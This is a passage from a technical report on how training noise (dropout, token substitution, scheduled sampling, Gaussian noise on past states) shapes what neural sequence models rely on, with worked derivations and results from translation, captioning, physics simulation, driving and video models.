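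Later work extends the idea to noise inside the network. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) finds that this noise also penalizes first derivatives. *On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (2021) shows that, in the limit of very large dimensions, adding Gaussian noise is equivalent to using a different activation function (the nonlinear step in each unit) plus a weighted form of weight decay.

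Bishop suggested minimising the penalty directly, which can be more convenient than adding noise. *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics* (2022) compares the two methods in reservoir computers, recurrent networks whose internal weights stay fixed. Trying a new noise level means recomputing all the network's internal responses, whereas an explicit penalty only has to be rescaled.

### Dropout as a penalty that spares rare features

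Dropout isn't small noise, since it removes a value completely. Wager, Wang and Liang (2013), in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, analysed it in logistic regression, a one-layer model for yes-or-no predictions. Suppose the model judges whether a film review is positive. Each word is a feature x_j with a weight β_j, the score is s = Σ_j x_j β_j, and the predicted probability is ŷ = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The loss on one review is

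log(1 + e^s) − y·s,

where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one.

Dropout on the features, with the usual rescaling, keeps the average of s unchanged, so on average it doesn't affect the second part of the loss. The first part is a curve that bends upwards, and random variation along such a curve raises its average. The increase is roughly half the curvature times the variance of s. The curvature is ŷ(1 − ŷ). At drop probability p, each feature has a variance of x_j²·p/(1 − p). Over all reviews i, the penalty is therefore about

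½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ_i ŷ_i(1 − ŷ_i) · Σ_j x_ij² β_j².

Weight decay would penalise every β_j² equally. Here the penalty depends on how often the feature appears and how confident the model is when it does. If "unwatchable" appears five times in 1,000 reviews and the model is 97% certain each time, ŷ(1 − ŷ) is about 0.03, so the word's squared weight is multiplied by about 5 × 0.03 = 0.15. If "film" appears in 800 of the reviews, with ŷ(1 − ŷ) averaging 0.15, its multiplier is 800 × 0.15 = 120. The penalty for a given weight on "film" is therefore 800 times the penalty for the same weight on "unwatchable".

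Wager and colleagues note in a footnote that dropout favours rare, informative features only if they work together with other features to make the prediction confident. This fits poorly with the original motivation for dropout, which was to stop units from depending on one another.

They tested the idea on artificial data with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 useless ones that were always active. With 75 training examples, dropout reached 73% accuracy on test cases where useful features were active, against 66% for weight decay. Over all test cases, dropout scored only slightly higher, at 55% against 53%. The useful features came in groups of ten that were active together, so the simulation suited dropout in the way the footnote describes. But dropout also beat weight decay on all six real text-classification datasets they tried, by between 0.6 and 1.9 percentage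 points.

In sequence models, a given dropout rate therefore doesn't weaken all cues equally. A rare but decisive token can keep a large weight.

Combinations that never occur in training incur no penalty under this formula, because their x_ij is always zero. The training data don't affect their weights either, so with dropout alone those weights keep their initial values. Weight decay pulls them to zero, as Proposition 1 requires.

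### Two cues that always agree

This invented example shows how noise can determine which cue a model relies on. The model receives a last-token cue L and a history cue H, each either +1 or −1. In training, both always equal the target. The model outputs w_L·L + w_H·H and is trained to minimise squared error.

Without noise, the error on every training example is (1 − w_L − w_H)², so any two weights that sum to 1 fit perfectly. When the cues conflict, with L = +1 and H = −1, weights (w_L, w_H) of (1, 0) give +1, (0, 1) give −1, and (½, ½) give 0. All three pairs fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which of these outputs the model gives.

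Now apply dropout, with probability 0.1 on the last-token cue and 0.5 on the history cue. The factor p/(1 − p) is 1/9 for the first and 1 for the second. The average loss, exactly this time, is

(1 − w_L − w_H)² + (1/9)·w_L² + w_H².

At the minimum, the slope with respect to each weight is zero, so

1 − w_L − w_H = w_L/9 and 1 − w_L − w_H = w_H.

So w_H = w_L/9, which gives w_L = 9/11 and w_H = 1/11. When the cues conflict, the output is 8/11 (about 0.73) towards the last token. When they agree, the output is 10/11 instead of 1, so the noise slightly reduces ordinary accuracy.

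| Dropout on last token | Dropout on history | w_L | w_H | Output when L = +1, H = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.82 | −0.73 |

In the fourth row, very light dropout moves the model almost as far as heavy dropout. This happens because all the solutions are equally good without noise, so even a tiny penalty determines which one the model learns. The balance depends mainly on the ratio between the two penalties.

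But a tiny penalty acts slowly. Gradient descent, which moves the weights downhill in small steps, quickly gets their sum right and then adjusts the balance between them. With rates of 0.1 and 0.5, adjusting the balance takes about 6 times as long as getting the sum right. With rates of 0.01 and 0.05, it takes about 65 times as long. If training stops early, the balance may stay close to where it began.

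### Token substitution as smoothing

Substitution needs a different analysis, which Xie and colleagues supplied for models that predict from one previous token w. Suppose substitution hits each context token with probability γ. Because the replacements follow the overall frequencies, every token appears as often in the noisy text as in the original. Of the places where the noisy text shows w, a share 1 − γ are untouched, and there the next token follows p(x|w). In the remaining share γ, the w has landed at a random place in the text, so the next token simply follows its overall frequency p(x). A model trained on the noisy text therefore learns

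p_γ(x|w) = (1 − γ)·p(x|w) + γ·p(x).

If x makes up 1% of the text but never follows w, substitution at γ = 0.2 raises the predicted probability of x after w from 0 to 0.002. Designers of n-gram models had long used this formula, called interpolation smoothing, to avoid giving unseen word pairs zero probability.

Masking differs because any w left in the noisy text is genuine, so the correct prediction after it remains p(x|w). Xie and colleagues also derive smoothing for masking, but they do so by averaging the model's predictions over many masked copies of the context. In practice, they gave the model one clean copy. Muneeb and Ohannessian (2024), in *Induced Model Matching*, confirm that when only the context is noisy, the smoothing formula requires a constant γ and replacements drawn according to overall frequency. A network trained with masks may still smooth somewhat, because it uses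 the same weights for masked and clean contexts.

One of Xie and colleagues' measurements fits this difference. They took models with nearly equal perplexity on the whole validation text and compared them on word pairs from that text that never occurred in training. Perplexity on the second word of these pairs was 2,881 with dropout alone, 2,760 with masking added and 2,612 with substitution added. For unseen three-word sequences, the figures were 381, 372 and 365. These improvements are at most about 9%, on ordinary text with new word combinations, so they show only a small benefit on mildly unfamiliar input. Substitution also moved the predictions closer to the overall word frequencies, the side effect that made Bau and Andreas's natural-language results hard to interpret.

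The main results of the 2017 paper concern ordinary accuracy. The last column shows BLEU, a translation score that measures overlap with human translations, where higher is better.

| Noise | Penn Treebank perplexity, large model | Text8 perplexity | English–German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 123.6 | 24.6 |
| Masking | 75.5 | 110.7 | 25.3 |
| Token substitution | 76.1 | 111.3 | 25.5 |
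| Kneser–Ney noise | 73.4 | 110.6 | 26.0 |

The models in the first and third columns also had dropout, while those in the second did not. Kneser–Ney noise, named after an n-gram smoothing method, favors replacement words that occur after many different words. "Francisco" is common but nearly always follows "San", so it is a poor replacement elsewhere. This variant changes the prediction target as well as the input. In translation, applying it only to the German output raised the score by 1.0 BLEU points, compared with 0.2 when applying it only to the English source. The models were small long short-term memory networks trained on at most 15.3 million tokens, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

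Smoothing with any γ above zero makes p_γ(x|w) differ from the true p(x|w), even for pairs that occur thousands of times. Muneeb and Ohannessian prove a related result for an idealised form of noise. They construct a case where the best solution under noise is not the true model, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent the true model. They treat this as a defect, which it is if the goal is accuracy. An engineer who uses noise to control how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs wants some bias of this kind, and has to decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for it.

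*Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (Kong, Melis and colleagues, 2019) connects substitution with dropout. Replacing a word in the input is the same as keeping the word and replacing its embedding, so substitution can be described as random sampling of the network's weights. A word's vector sometimes becomes another word's vector under substitution, and sometimes becomes zero under word-level dropout. Under a Bayesian reading of this sampling, both methods also add a form of weight decay, and for substitution its strength depends on word frequencies. Their effects on unfamiliar input can still differ, because only the zero vector is recognisable as noise.

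### When the last token is probably a mistake

With only one token of context, a model can't tell a genuine w from a substituted one, so the chance that it is genuine is always 1 − γ. Earlier tokens provide evidence. Let c be the earlier context and v the token that follows it. If only v can be corrupted, Bayes' rule gives

P(v is genuine) = (1 − γ)·p(v|c) / [(1 − γ)·p(v|c) + γ·p(v)].

Suppose v has probability 0.0001 after this context and 0.01 in the text overall. With γ = 0.1, the numerator is 0.00009 and the denominator is 0.00109, so the probability that v is genuine is about 0.08. If v isn't genuine, the best prediction is the global predictor's, which treats the last token as a misprint. The best prediction therefore gives 92% of the weight to the global predictor and 8% to the prediction that assumes v is genuine.

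| Substitution rate γ | Surprising token, p(v\|c) = 0.0001 | Ordinary token, p(v\|c) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 | 0.9998 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.998 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The entries give the probability that the token is genuine when its overall frequency is 0.01. In principle, 1% substitution is enough to make a model discount the evidence from this surprising token by half, while hardly affecting its use of ordinary tokens.

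This works because the noise changes the training distribution. At γ = 0.1, v follows c about eleven times as often as in the clean text, and a token that could never follow c now does about one time in a thousand. The surprising context is no longer out of distribution, and the loss directly trains the model to respond to it in a particular way.

Masking creates no such examples. It teaches a model to manage without a token when a blank replaces it, but that ability may not carry over to cases where a wrong but normal-looking token replaces it.

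The argument also requires more of the model than the two-cue example, where the last token had one fixed weight. Here the model has to compare v with c and reduce the weight only when they fit badly together. A model that adds up separate contributions from the history and the last token can't do that.

### Noise in recurrent states

*Noisin* (Dieng, Ranganath and colleagues, 2018) studies noise in the hidden states of recurrent networks. The noise is meant to be unbiased, meaning that the noisy hidden state equals the clean one on average. Under the strictest version of this condition, the average training loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus a nonnegative term. This term is close to half the variance that the noise causes in the output scores, weighted by the curvature of the loss. It has the same structure as the dropout penalty in logistic regression.

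Ordinary dropout inside a recurrent network does not meet the condition, because the network applies curved functions to the noisy values. Suppose a unit passes the value 2 through tanh, which gives 0.96. Dropout at 0.5 changes the value to either 0 or 4, so the output is either 0 or nearly 1, with an average of 0.5. Rescaling has preserved the average input but almost halved the average output. The extra term in the loss can then be negative, so it is not guaranteed to act as a penalty.

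Dieng and colleagues report perplexities up to 12.2% lower than with dropout on the Penn Treebank and up to 9.4% lower on Wikitext-2. They also observe that noise at every step limits how much information the hidden state can carry, which is more useful here than the gains in ordinary accuracy.

That limit affects old information most. Suppose that, in the two-cue example, a linear network copies the history cue through five steps, with dropout at 0.1 each time, but copies the last-token cue through only one. The variance builds up over the steps, so the penalty factor is (1/0.9)⁵ − 1, or about 0.69, for the history cue, compared with 0.11 for the last token. When the cues conflict, the output is 0.66 towards the last token, even though the dropout rate is the same everywhere. Bau and Andreas found an effect in the same direction for state dropout.

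In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) treat the network as an approximation to a continuous process driven by its inputs. They show that noise in the hidden states favours flatter minima (solutions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss), more stable dynamics and, in classification, larger margins between classes. In their experiments, the noisy networks were more robust to several kinds of corrupted input.

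Stability means that a disturbance to the hidden state shrinks over time instead of growing. If each step multiplies a disturbance by 0.8, about a tenth of it remains after ten steps. At 1.1, it grows to 2.6 times its original size. A stable network should therefore recover sooner from a wrong token earlier in the text. But the effect of a surprising last token has had no time to fade, and a network that quickly loses earlier context has less of it to offset that effect. Noise in the states could plausibly make a model more robust to early errors but more easily misled by recent ones.

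### Why the measured shifts are smaller

The automata are the sharpest test of the simple Bayes argument, because the surprising symbol has zero probability after the context. By that argument, any amount of substitution should move a fully trained network all the way to the global predictor, but Bau and Andreas found only a modest rise in that predictor's accuracy.

Much of the gap may come from noise in the earlier tokens, which the simple argument assumes are clean. About half of the symbols are legal in any given state, so the network can't detect about half of the random substitutions when they happen. Suppose the network assigns 95% probability to one state and then reads a symbol that isn't legal in that state. Either noise replaced the symbol or the network had the wrong state. With 10% substitution, a rough calculation puts the chance that the symbol is genuine at about one in three,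 rising to about two in three if the network assigned the state only 80% probability. Even an ideal predictor would then still give considerable weight to the last symbol.

For natural language, the theory doesn't always predict a large shift, because some of the test contexts were only mildly surprising. For example, a token with a probability of 0.004 both after its context and overall is still genuine nine times in ten under 10% substitution. Only the more extreme contexts should show a strong effect, and averaging over all the contexts would dilute it.

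Training is also finite. To predict as well as possible under substitution, a network has to learn how surprising each token is in its context, and a small network trained on little text may learn this only crudely. As the toy example showed, when the penalty is weak, settling the balance between two cues may take far more training than fitting the data.

Dropout rarely affects just one source of information. A recurrent network's hidden state holds both the last token and the history, so dropout on the state damages both. The network can also reduce the noise in a cue by storing it in many units. If it spreads the cue evenly over 100 units with independent masks, the variance falls by a factor of 100, and so does the penalty on relying on the cue. Dropout may still shift the model's reliance in the same direction, but the size of the shift no longer depends on the drop rate alone.

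These formulas don't fully determine how noise affects a deep network. Bishop's result applies only when the noise is small, whereas dropout often removes a tenth or more of the values in a layer. The formula of Wager and colleagues treats the features as fixed, but a deep network learns its features during training, and dropout influences which ones it learns. Their approximation is also less accurate for very confident predictions, where it underestimates the penalty. The theory therefore gives good reasons to expect noise to push a model in a particular direction, but much weaker grounds for predicting how far.

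Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations with an experiment on the automata, corrupting only the last symbol before each prediction, keeping the earlier ones clean, and training until the balance between the predictors stops changing. If noise in the history explains most of the gap, the network should move close to the global predictor, even at a substitution rate of 1%. If the network doesn't move close, it is more likely that networks of this kind have trouble learning when to rely less on a token.

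## Tests on corrupted text, new domains and the model's own errors

According to the Bayes argument, token substitution works because it puts surprising tokens into the training data. If noise helps mainly in this way, it should protect a model against the corruption it imitates and little else. Machine translation allows a clear test because researchers can corrupt the source text one way during training and another way during testing.

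### Misspelt input to translation systems

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems to translate TED talks from French, German and Czech into English. Their main system builds a vector for each source word from its letters, using filters that detect patterns in short runs of characters. They corrupted the source text by swapping two neighbouring letters, shuffling some or all of the letters in each word, or replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. They also collected real misspellings from Wikipedia edits and language learners' essays. They replaced every word that had a recorded misspelling with a misspelled version, which changed about 40% of the words in the German test set.

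The table gives BLEU scores for German.

| Noise in training | Clean test | Shuffled letters | Keyboard typos | Real misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Shuffled letters | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard typos | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Real misspellings | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three mixed | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Training on one kind of noise almost completely restored translation quality on text with that noise, but did not help with other kinds. Training on a mixture protected against every kind in it, and lowered the score on clean text by 3.5 points.

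Training on real misspellings looks like the best single choice for practical use, but its score on misspelt text is inflated because the training and test errors came from the same list. That list had only two or three wrong forms for each word, so the model could learn many of them individually. Training also replaced every word on the list with a misspelling, so the model never saw the correct forms, which may explain its poor score on clean text.

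Noise did protect against some corruption that it didn't imitate exactly. The model trained on fully shuffled words scored 33.4 on words with two letters swapped, while the model trained on swaps scored only 2.2 on fully shuffled words. The filter weights suggest a reason. After training on shuffled words, the weights within each filter were nearly uniform, so the filters roughly added up the letters and ignored their order. A model that ignores letter order can cope with any reordering, though not with a wrong letter. This fits the theory better than protection against only the imitated noise would, since the noise made letter order an unreliable cue and the protection extended to other changes in letter order.

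Belinkov and Bisk found that none of their artificial noises helped much with real misspellings. They examined about 40 of the German errors and classified 34% as phonetic, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and 32% as omitted letters, which none of the artificial noises produced.

In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) left 60% of source tokens clean and gave each of the others a random deletion, insertion, substitution or swap, in equal shares. They drew fresh noise on every pass through the data, whereas Belinkov and Bisk had used a fixed noisy copy. On text with as many real misspellings as the lists allowed, the German score rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the loss caused by the misspellings. French recovered 28% of its loss and Czech 21%. Scores on clean text changed by less than one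 point in each language.

Deletion mattered most. Without it, the German score fell from 23.3 to 15.0. The score fell to 18.8 without insertion, 20.2 without substitution and 23.1 without swaps. Deletion may matter most simply because omissions are common among the real errors. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest instead that deletion and insertion both change the distances between letters, which forces the filters to tolerate letters in unexpected places. The large effect of insertion favours their explanation, because added letters were not among the common errors in Belinkov and Bisk's sample.

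Deletion alone raised the score only to 17.4, and substitution alone slightly lowered it. The full mixture scored much higher than any single type of noise, but the single-noise runs corrupted only 10% of the tokens instead of 40%, so some of the mixture's advantage may come from the greater amount of noise.

The gains also depend on how much of the text is misspelled. When real misspellings affected 39% of German tokens, training with noise added 10.9 points. The gain fell to 3.4 points when they affected 10% of tokens, and to 0.2 at 2.4%. On clean text, training with noise lowered the score by 0.7 points.

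The noise did not help with informal writing either. Karpukhin and colleagues tested it on MTNT, a collection of Reddit comments that Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, presents as a testbed for translating noisy social media text. The score fell from 21.1 to 20.6 from English to French and rose from 23.6 to 24.1 in the other direction. The difficulties in these comments include new words and names, emoticons, borrowed English and shortened forms such as "catho" for "catholique". Random changes to single letters hardly resemble these, and misspellings are not especially frequent. *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise* (2019) instead imitates the kinds of variation found in social media, and reports that this recovers part of the accuracy lost on naturally noisy text. Both results would be expected if noise must disturb the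 same cues as the real text does in order to help.

Peters and Martins, in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (2024), compared older translation systems with recent multilingual ones and with large language models. The newer models were far more robust to many kinds of noise, even when scores on clean text were similar, and the developers of the open models had not used any technique designed for robustness. A plausible reason is that web training text already contains many misspellings and much informal writing, so this input is no longer out of distribution. Artificial noise would then help less with ordinary typos, but this reasoning does not cover corruption that is still rare on the web.

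### Source text and written output in a new domain

A translation system chooses the next token based on the source sentence and the prefix, which is the part of the translation it has already written. Relying too much on the prefix can produce a hallucination, which in translation means fluent output unrelated to the source.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained transformers on German–English medical text and tested them on IT documents, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Human judges classed 33–35% of the translations in the new domains as hallucinations, compared with 1–2% in the medical domain. One system translated a line of the Koran about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines", a warning that would fit in a medicine leaflet.

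To find out how the model arrives at such output, the researchers measured the probability it gave to each token of the correct translation and of a distractor, a random medical sentence of equal length. In a new domain, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only at the first few tokens. After that, the two sentences had similar probabilities, so once the model has begun an unrelated sentence, the correct translation has little advantage over continuing that sentence.

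Wang and Sennrich attribute part of this to exposure bias, a mismatch in which the model predicts each word from a human-written prefix in training but from its own output in use. The human prefix is always correct, so training never penalises the model for relying on it. They tested this explanation with minimum risk training, which follows ordinary training and lets the model learn from its own prefixes. The model generates several complete translations of each source sentence, which are scored by their overlap with the human translation, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

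Minimum risk training lowered the hallucination rate from 35% to 29% for one baseline and from 33% to 26% for a stronger one, so about four-fifths of the hallucinations remained. BLEU rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points in the new domains but barely changed in the medical domain, so an ordinary held-out test would have missed the benefit. Minimum risk training also replaces a token-by-token loss with a score for whole sentences, which could account for some of the improvement.

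Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured reliance on the prefix more directly. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, traces the raw score of the model's top choice back through the network. At every layer, it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit holds a share of 0.6 and its inputs contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first input receives 0.45, the second 0.15 and the third nothing. The total stays the same at every layer, so the shares of all the source and prefix tokens sum to 1, and the source's contribution is the sum of its tokens' shares.

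In a transformer trained on a million English–French sentence pairs, the source sentence's contribution to predictions fell steadily as the translation grew longer. When Voita and colleagues replaced the translation's prefix with part of an unrelated French sentence, the source's contribution dropped sharply, even if the replacement was a single token. One would expect this pattern before a hallucination. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million pairs, generally relied more on the source.

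They also trained models with 10% of the tokens replaced by random ones. They call this word dropout, which is token substitution in this report's terms. Feeding these models unrelated prefixes had the following effects.

| Training | Contribution of the source |
|---|---|
| Substitution in the prefix | Rises |
| Substitution in the source | Falls |
| Minimum risk training | Rises most |

When the model had written the prefixes itself, substitution in the prefix again raised the source's contribution, but substitution in the source made no noticeable difference.

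The effect is in the same direction as in the two-cue example, since the model relies less on whichever input the noise has made unreliable. The result also fills part of a gap left by Bau and Andreas, who never tested noise in a transformer trained on natural text. The same principle seems to hold, although here the model weighs two separate texts against each other instead of weighing the last token against the tokens before it.

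This evidence for control is incomplete. The experiment used a single noise rate, so it can't show how the balance would change at 5% or 20%. The attribution method ignores negative contributions, and other ways of dividing up the score could give different shares. Voita and colleagues also measured the source's contribution in these comparisons, not the rate of hallucination. Minimum risk training raised the source's contribution in their experiment and reduced hallucinations in Wang and Sennrich's, so substitution in the prefix could plausibly reduce hallucinations too. Counting hallucinations at several substitution rates would show whether it does.

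Training with noise makes a model rely less on the prefix everywhere, even on familiar text, where the prefix is a good guide. Miceli Barone, Birch and Sennrich (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Recurrent Decoders with Random Network Distillation*, tried to reduce this reliance only when the context is unfamiliar. They trained a small network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the hidden states that occur in the training data. The copy is poor on states unlike those, so they used its error to measure unfamiliarity. During use, the language model multiplies its hidden state by exp(−error), which leaves a familiar state almost unchanged but shrinks an unfamiliar one towards zero, so that the model loses much of its context.

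They applied this to GRUs that take pieces of words as input. A model trained on the Penn Treebank (news text) improved on all eight unfamiliar test sets. On medical text, for example, its perplexity fell from 5,658 to 4,520, while in its own domain it rose only from 27.9 to 28.2. A model trained on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia articles) gave mixed results, and its perplexity on subtitles rose from 564 to 657.

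Some of the benefit came from more cautious predictions. When Miceli Barone and colleagues shrank only the values used for the prediction and left the model's memory unchanged, perplexity on medical text fell to 4,899, a drop about two-thirds as large as the full improvement. More cautious predictions may also explain part of Bau and Andreas's results on natural language.

### When a model reads its own output

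Wrong tokens are hard to avoid in long outputs. If a model has a 2% chance of choosing a bad token at each step, the chance of at least one in 50 tokens is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. The model may recover from a bad token, but if it doesn't, it may write nonsense from that point on, which is called compounding error.

A model's own output isn't always difficult for it to process; the risk comes from occasional bad prefixes. Voita and colleagues found that their translation system relied more on the source when given its own prefixes than when given prefixes from human translations, perhaps because machine translations use fewer rare words and simpler grammar.

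In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed feeding the model some of its own output during training. At each step, the model receives the true previous token with probability ε and otherwise a token sampled from its own predictions. The target is still the true next token. The probability ε starts close to 1, because an untrained model would produce gibberish, and decreases on a fixed schedule during training.

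They compared this with other kinds of noise in a recurrent network that wrote captions for photographs. Higher is better on both measures of overlap with human captions.

| Training method | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| With dropout | 28.1 | 87.0 |
| Random tokens, same schedule | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| Model's own tokens throughout | 11.2 | 49.7 |

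Dropout raised the probability that the model gave to human captions, the usual held-out measure, but made the captions it wrote slightly worse. Random tokens improved the written captions a little, and the model's own tokens improved them more, which suggests that noise works better when it resembles the errors the model will meet. Random tokens achieved less than a quarter as much gain as the model's own tokens in BLEU-4, but over half as much in CIDEr. Bengio and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

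The cause of the improvement is less clear in their parsing experiment, in which the network converts a sentence into a description of its grammar. Scheduled sampling raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1, and adding dropout raised it to 88.7. The training set had only 40,000 sentences, and the researchers say they can't tell whether sampling helped by reducing overfitting or by preparing the model for its own mistakes.

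Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling can teach a model to predict the wrong next word. Suppose the training data contain two sequences, "boiled egg" and "toasted bread", in equal numbers. In the second, scheduled sampling may replace "toasted" with "boiled" but still require "bread" as the next word. The model therefore learns to predict "bread" after "boiled".

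Huszár's formula for the average loss shows how large this bias is. Once the model predicts the first word correctly, the loss on the second word is lowest when

Q(x₂|x₁) = ε·P(x₂|x₁) + (1 − ε)·P(x₂),

where P is the true probability and Q the model's. At ε = 0.25, the model should give "egg" after "boiled" a probability of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, although the correct value is 1. At ε = 0, it should ignore the first word completely. Even unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network would not remove the bias.

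For two-word sequences, this is the same smoothing formula that Xie and colleagues derived for token substitution, with γ = 1 − ε. The model's own samples act like random replacements because they are unrelated to the target. Huszár warns that in the extreme case the best recurrent network would only count positions and predict the words common at each one. Its mistakes would then not affect its later predictions, but only because it would ignore everything it had written.

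The poor score for sampling throughout fits this account, though Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of learning under those conditions. Huszár suggests that scheduled sampling succeeded at captioning partly because training stopped before the model reached the solution that minimises the loss. The photograph may also have helped, because a captioning model that pays less attention to its earlier words can still rely on the image, as a translation system can rely on the source sentence. A language model that continues a text has no second input, so the same bias should harm it more.

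Minimum risk training scores the model's complete output, so it doesn't train the model to predict a particular next word after a prefix where that word no longer fits.

Dropout might also help a model recover from errors, since it trains the network to predict from a damaged hidden state. The direct evidence is weak. *Analysing Dropout and Compounding Errors in Neural Language Models* (O'Neill and Bollegala, 2018) compared several forms of dropout in small recurrent networks. One form keeps the same random mask for every token in a sequence, and another raises the dropout rate gradually from zero to 0.3 during training. For a long short-term memory network trained on WikiText-2, raising the rate gradually gave a test perplexity as low as 125.5, compared with 136.8 for ordinary dropout throughout the network.

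O'Neill and Bollegala looked for compounding errors by plotting perplexity at each of ten successive steps. It rose towards the end on WikiText-2 but not on the Penn Treebank, where preprocessing had removed the rare words. They also reported that perplexity rose more slowly when the dropout mask changed at every step than when it stayed fixed. This may be because a changing mask trains the network on more varied disruption. But ten steps is a short span, and some positions in a text may be harder to predict than others. Their comparison of dropout methods also lacks a network trained without dropout, so it can't show whether dropout reduces compounding error. A better test would insert the same wrong token into many texts and measure how long each model takes to return to its normal predictions.

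### Noise on past states in simulators, driving and video

Random tokens imitate a language model's mistakes only crudely, because those mistakes are usually plausible words. The human continuation may also be the wrong target after a wrong word. Both problems are much smaller when a model predicts physical positions or images, because its errors are often small numerical deviations. Gaussian noise resembles these deviations fairly well, and the training target can direct the model back towards the undisturbed path.

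In *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks*, Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues (2020) used noise to train a network that simulates water, sand and other materials as collections of particles. The network predicts one small step of motion from the particles' recent velocities. In use, it takes its own predictions as input for hundreds or thousands of steps, so slight errors in the velocities accumulate. The researchers therefore added random noise to the past velocities during training, letting it build up over successive steps as real prediction errors do. In their ablation, an intermediate amount of noise gave the most accurate long simulations but increased the error on a single step from a clean state, so choosing the noise level by single-step accuracy would have led to too little noise.

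Driving raises a different problem, because a network can rely too heavily on the car's past motion. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) describes a network that learned to drive by imitating human drivers, with the car's recent motion as one of its inputs. In the recordings, a car that is slowing down near a stop sign nearly always goes on to stop, so a network can predict the driver's behaviour from the deceleration without learning anything about the sign. When the network is driving, it has to start braking before there is any deceleration to use as a cue. Bansal and colleagues removed the past motion from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network had to learn from the road scene as well.

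This is dropout applied to one entire input. Much as in the two-cue example, the designers knew which cue would fail in use and damaged that one. Dropout was not enough by itself, so they also had to train on artificially disturbed trajectories, which showed the network how to return to its lane, and add penalties for events such as collisions.

GameNGen, which generates the video game Doom frame by frame, is closer to the particle simulator. Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, trained a network to predict the next frame from earlier frames and the player's actions. Each generated frame becomes part of the input for later ones, so small errors accumulate. In one comparison, with the player standing still, the picture deteriorated rapidly after 20 to 30 frames. The researchers then added Gaussian noise of varying strength to the earlier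 frames during training and gave the network the noise level as an input. With this change, the same 50-frame sequence showed no such deterioration. Knowing the noise level lets the network learn to rely less on past frames when they are badly corrupted, while still using clean ones fully.

Noise of this kind only approximates the errors of a video model, which may distort an object's shape or change its colour. *Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead makes a video model generate its own earlier frames during training and predict later frames from them. As in scheduled sampling, the model trains on its own output, but the loss scores the generated video as a whole, so each new frame doesn't have to match a recording from which the earlier frames have already diverged. Developers no longer need to guess what the model's errors will look like, but they have to generate video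 throughout training.

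## Experiments on inputs longer than those in training

When a document is longer than those in training, the model's internal values drift away from any that shorter texts produced. The document itself contains no obvious damage that training noise could imitate. Developers usually train the model further on long texts, which is expensive. Some researchers have instead kept the training texts short and added randomness to the network's internal values.

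(Below, 1K stands for 1,024 tokens, so 4K is 4,096 tokens and 256K is about 262,000.)

### Long training on short texts

More training on short texts can make a model worse at long ones. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, trained a small Mamba-2 network on texts of 1K tokens. Mamba-2 is a state space model, a modern kind of recurrent network. Early in training, the network predicted text beyond position 1K just as well as it predicted earlier text. After about 13 billion tokens of training, it began to fail beyond position 1K, but its predictions within the first 1K tokens stayed good.

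Vasylenko and colleagues report the same decline in transformers. They trained models with 400 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, in texts of 2K tokens, and tested them at 4K and 8K tokens on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks such as finding a fact in a long document. With weight decay, the RULER score peaked between steps 12,000 and 28,000 of about 80,000 and then fell. Without weight decay, the peak was 55% higher and came at step 44,000, but the score fell to almost half that peak by the end of training. With the best form of dropout, the score at step 44,000 was another 60% higher and declined much less afterwards. These results are from the best of three runs in each setting, but the averages over all three give the same ranking at the end of training.

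Vasylenko and colleagues call this length-based overfitting. An ordinary held-out test wouldn't reveal it, because held-out texts are normally cut to the same length as the training texts.

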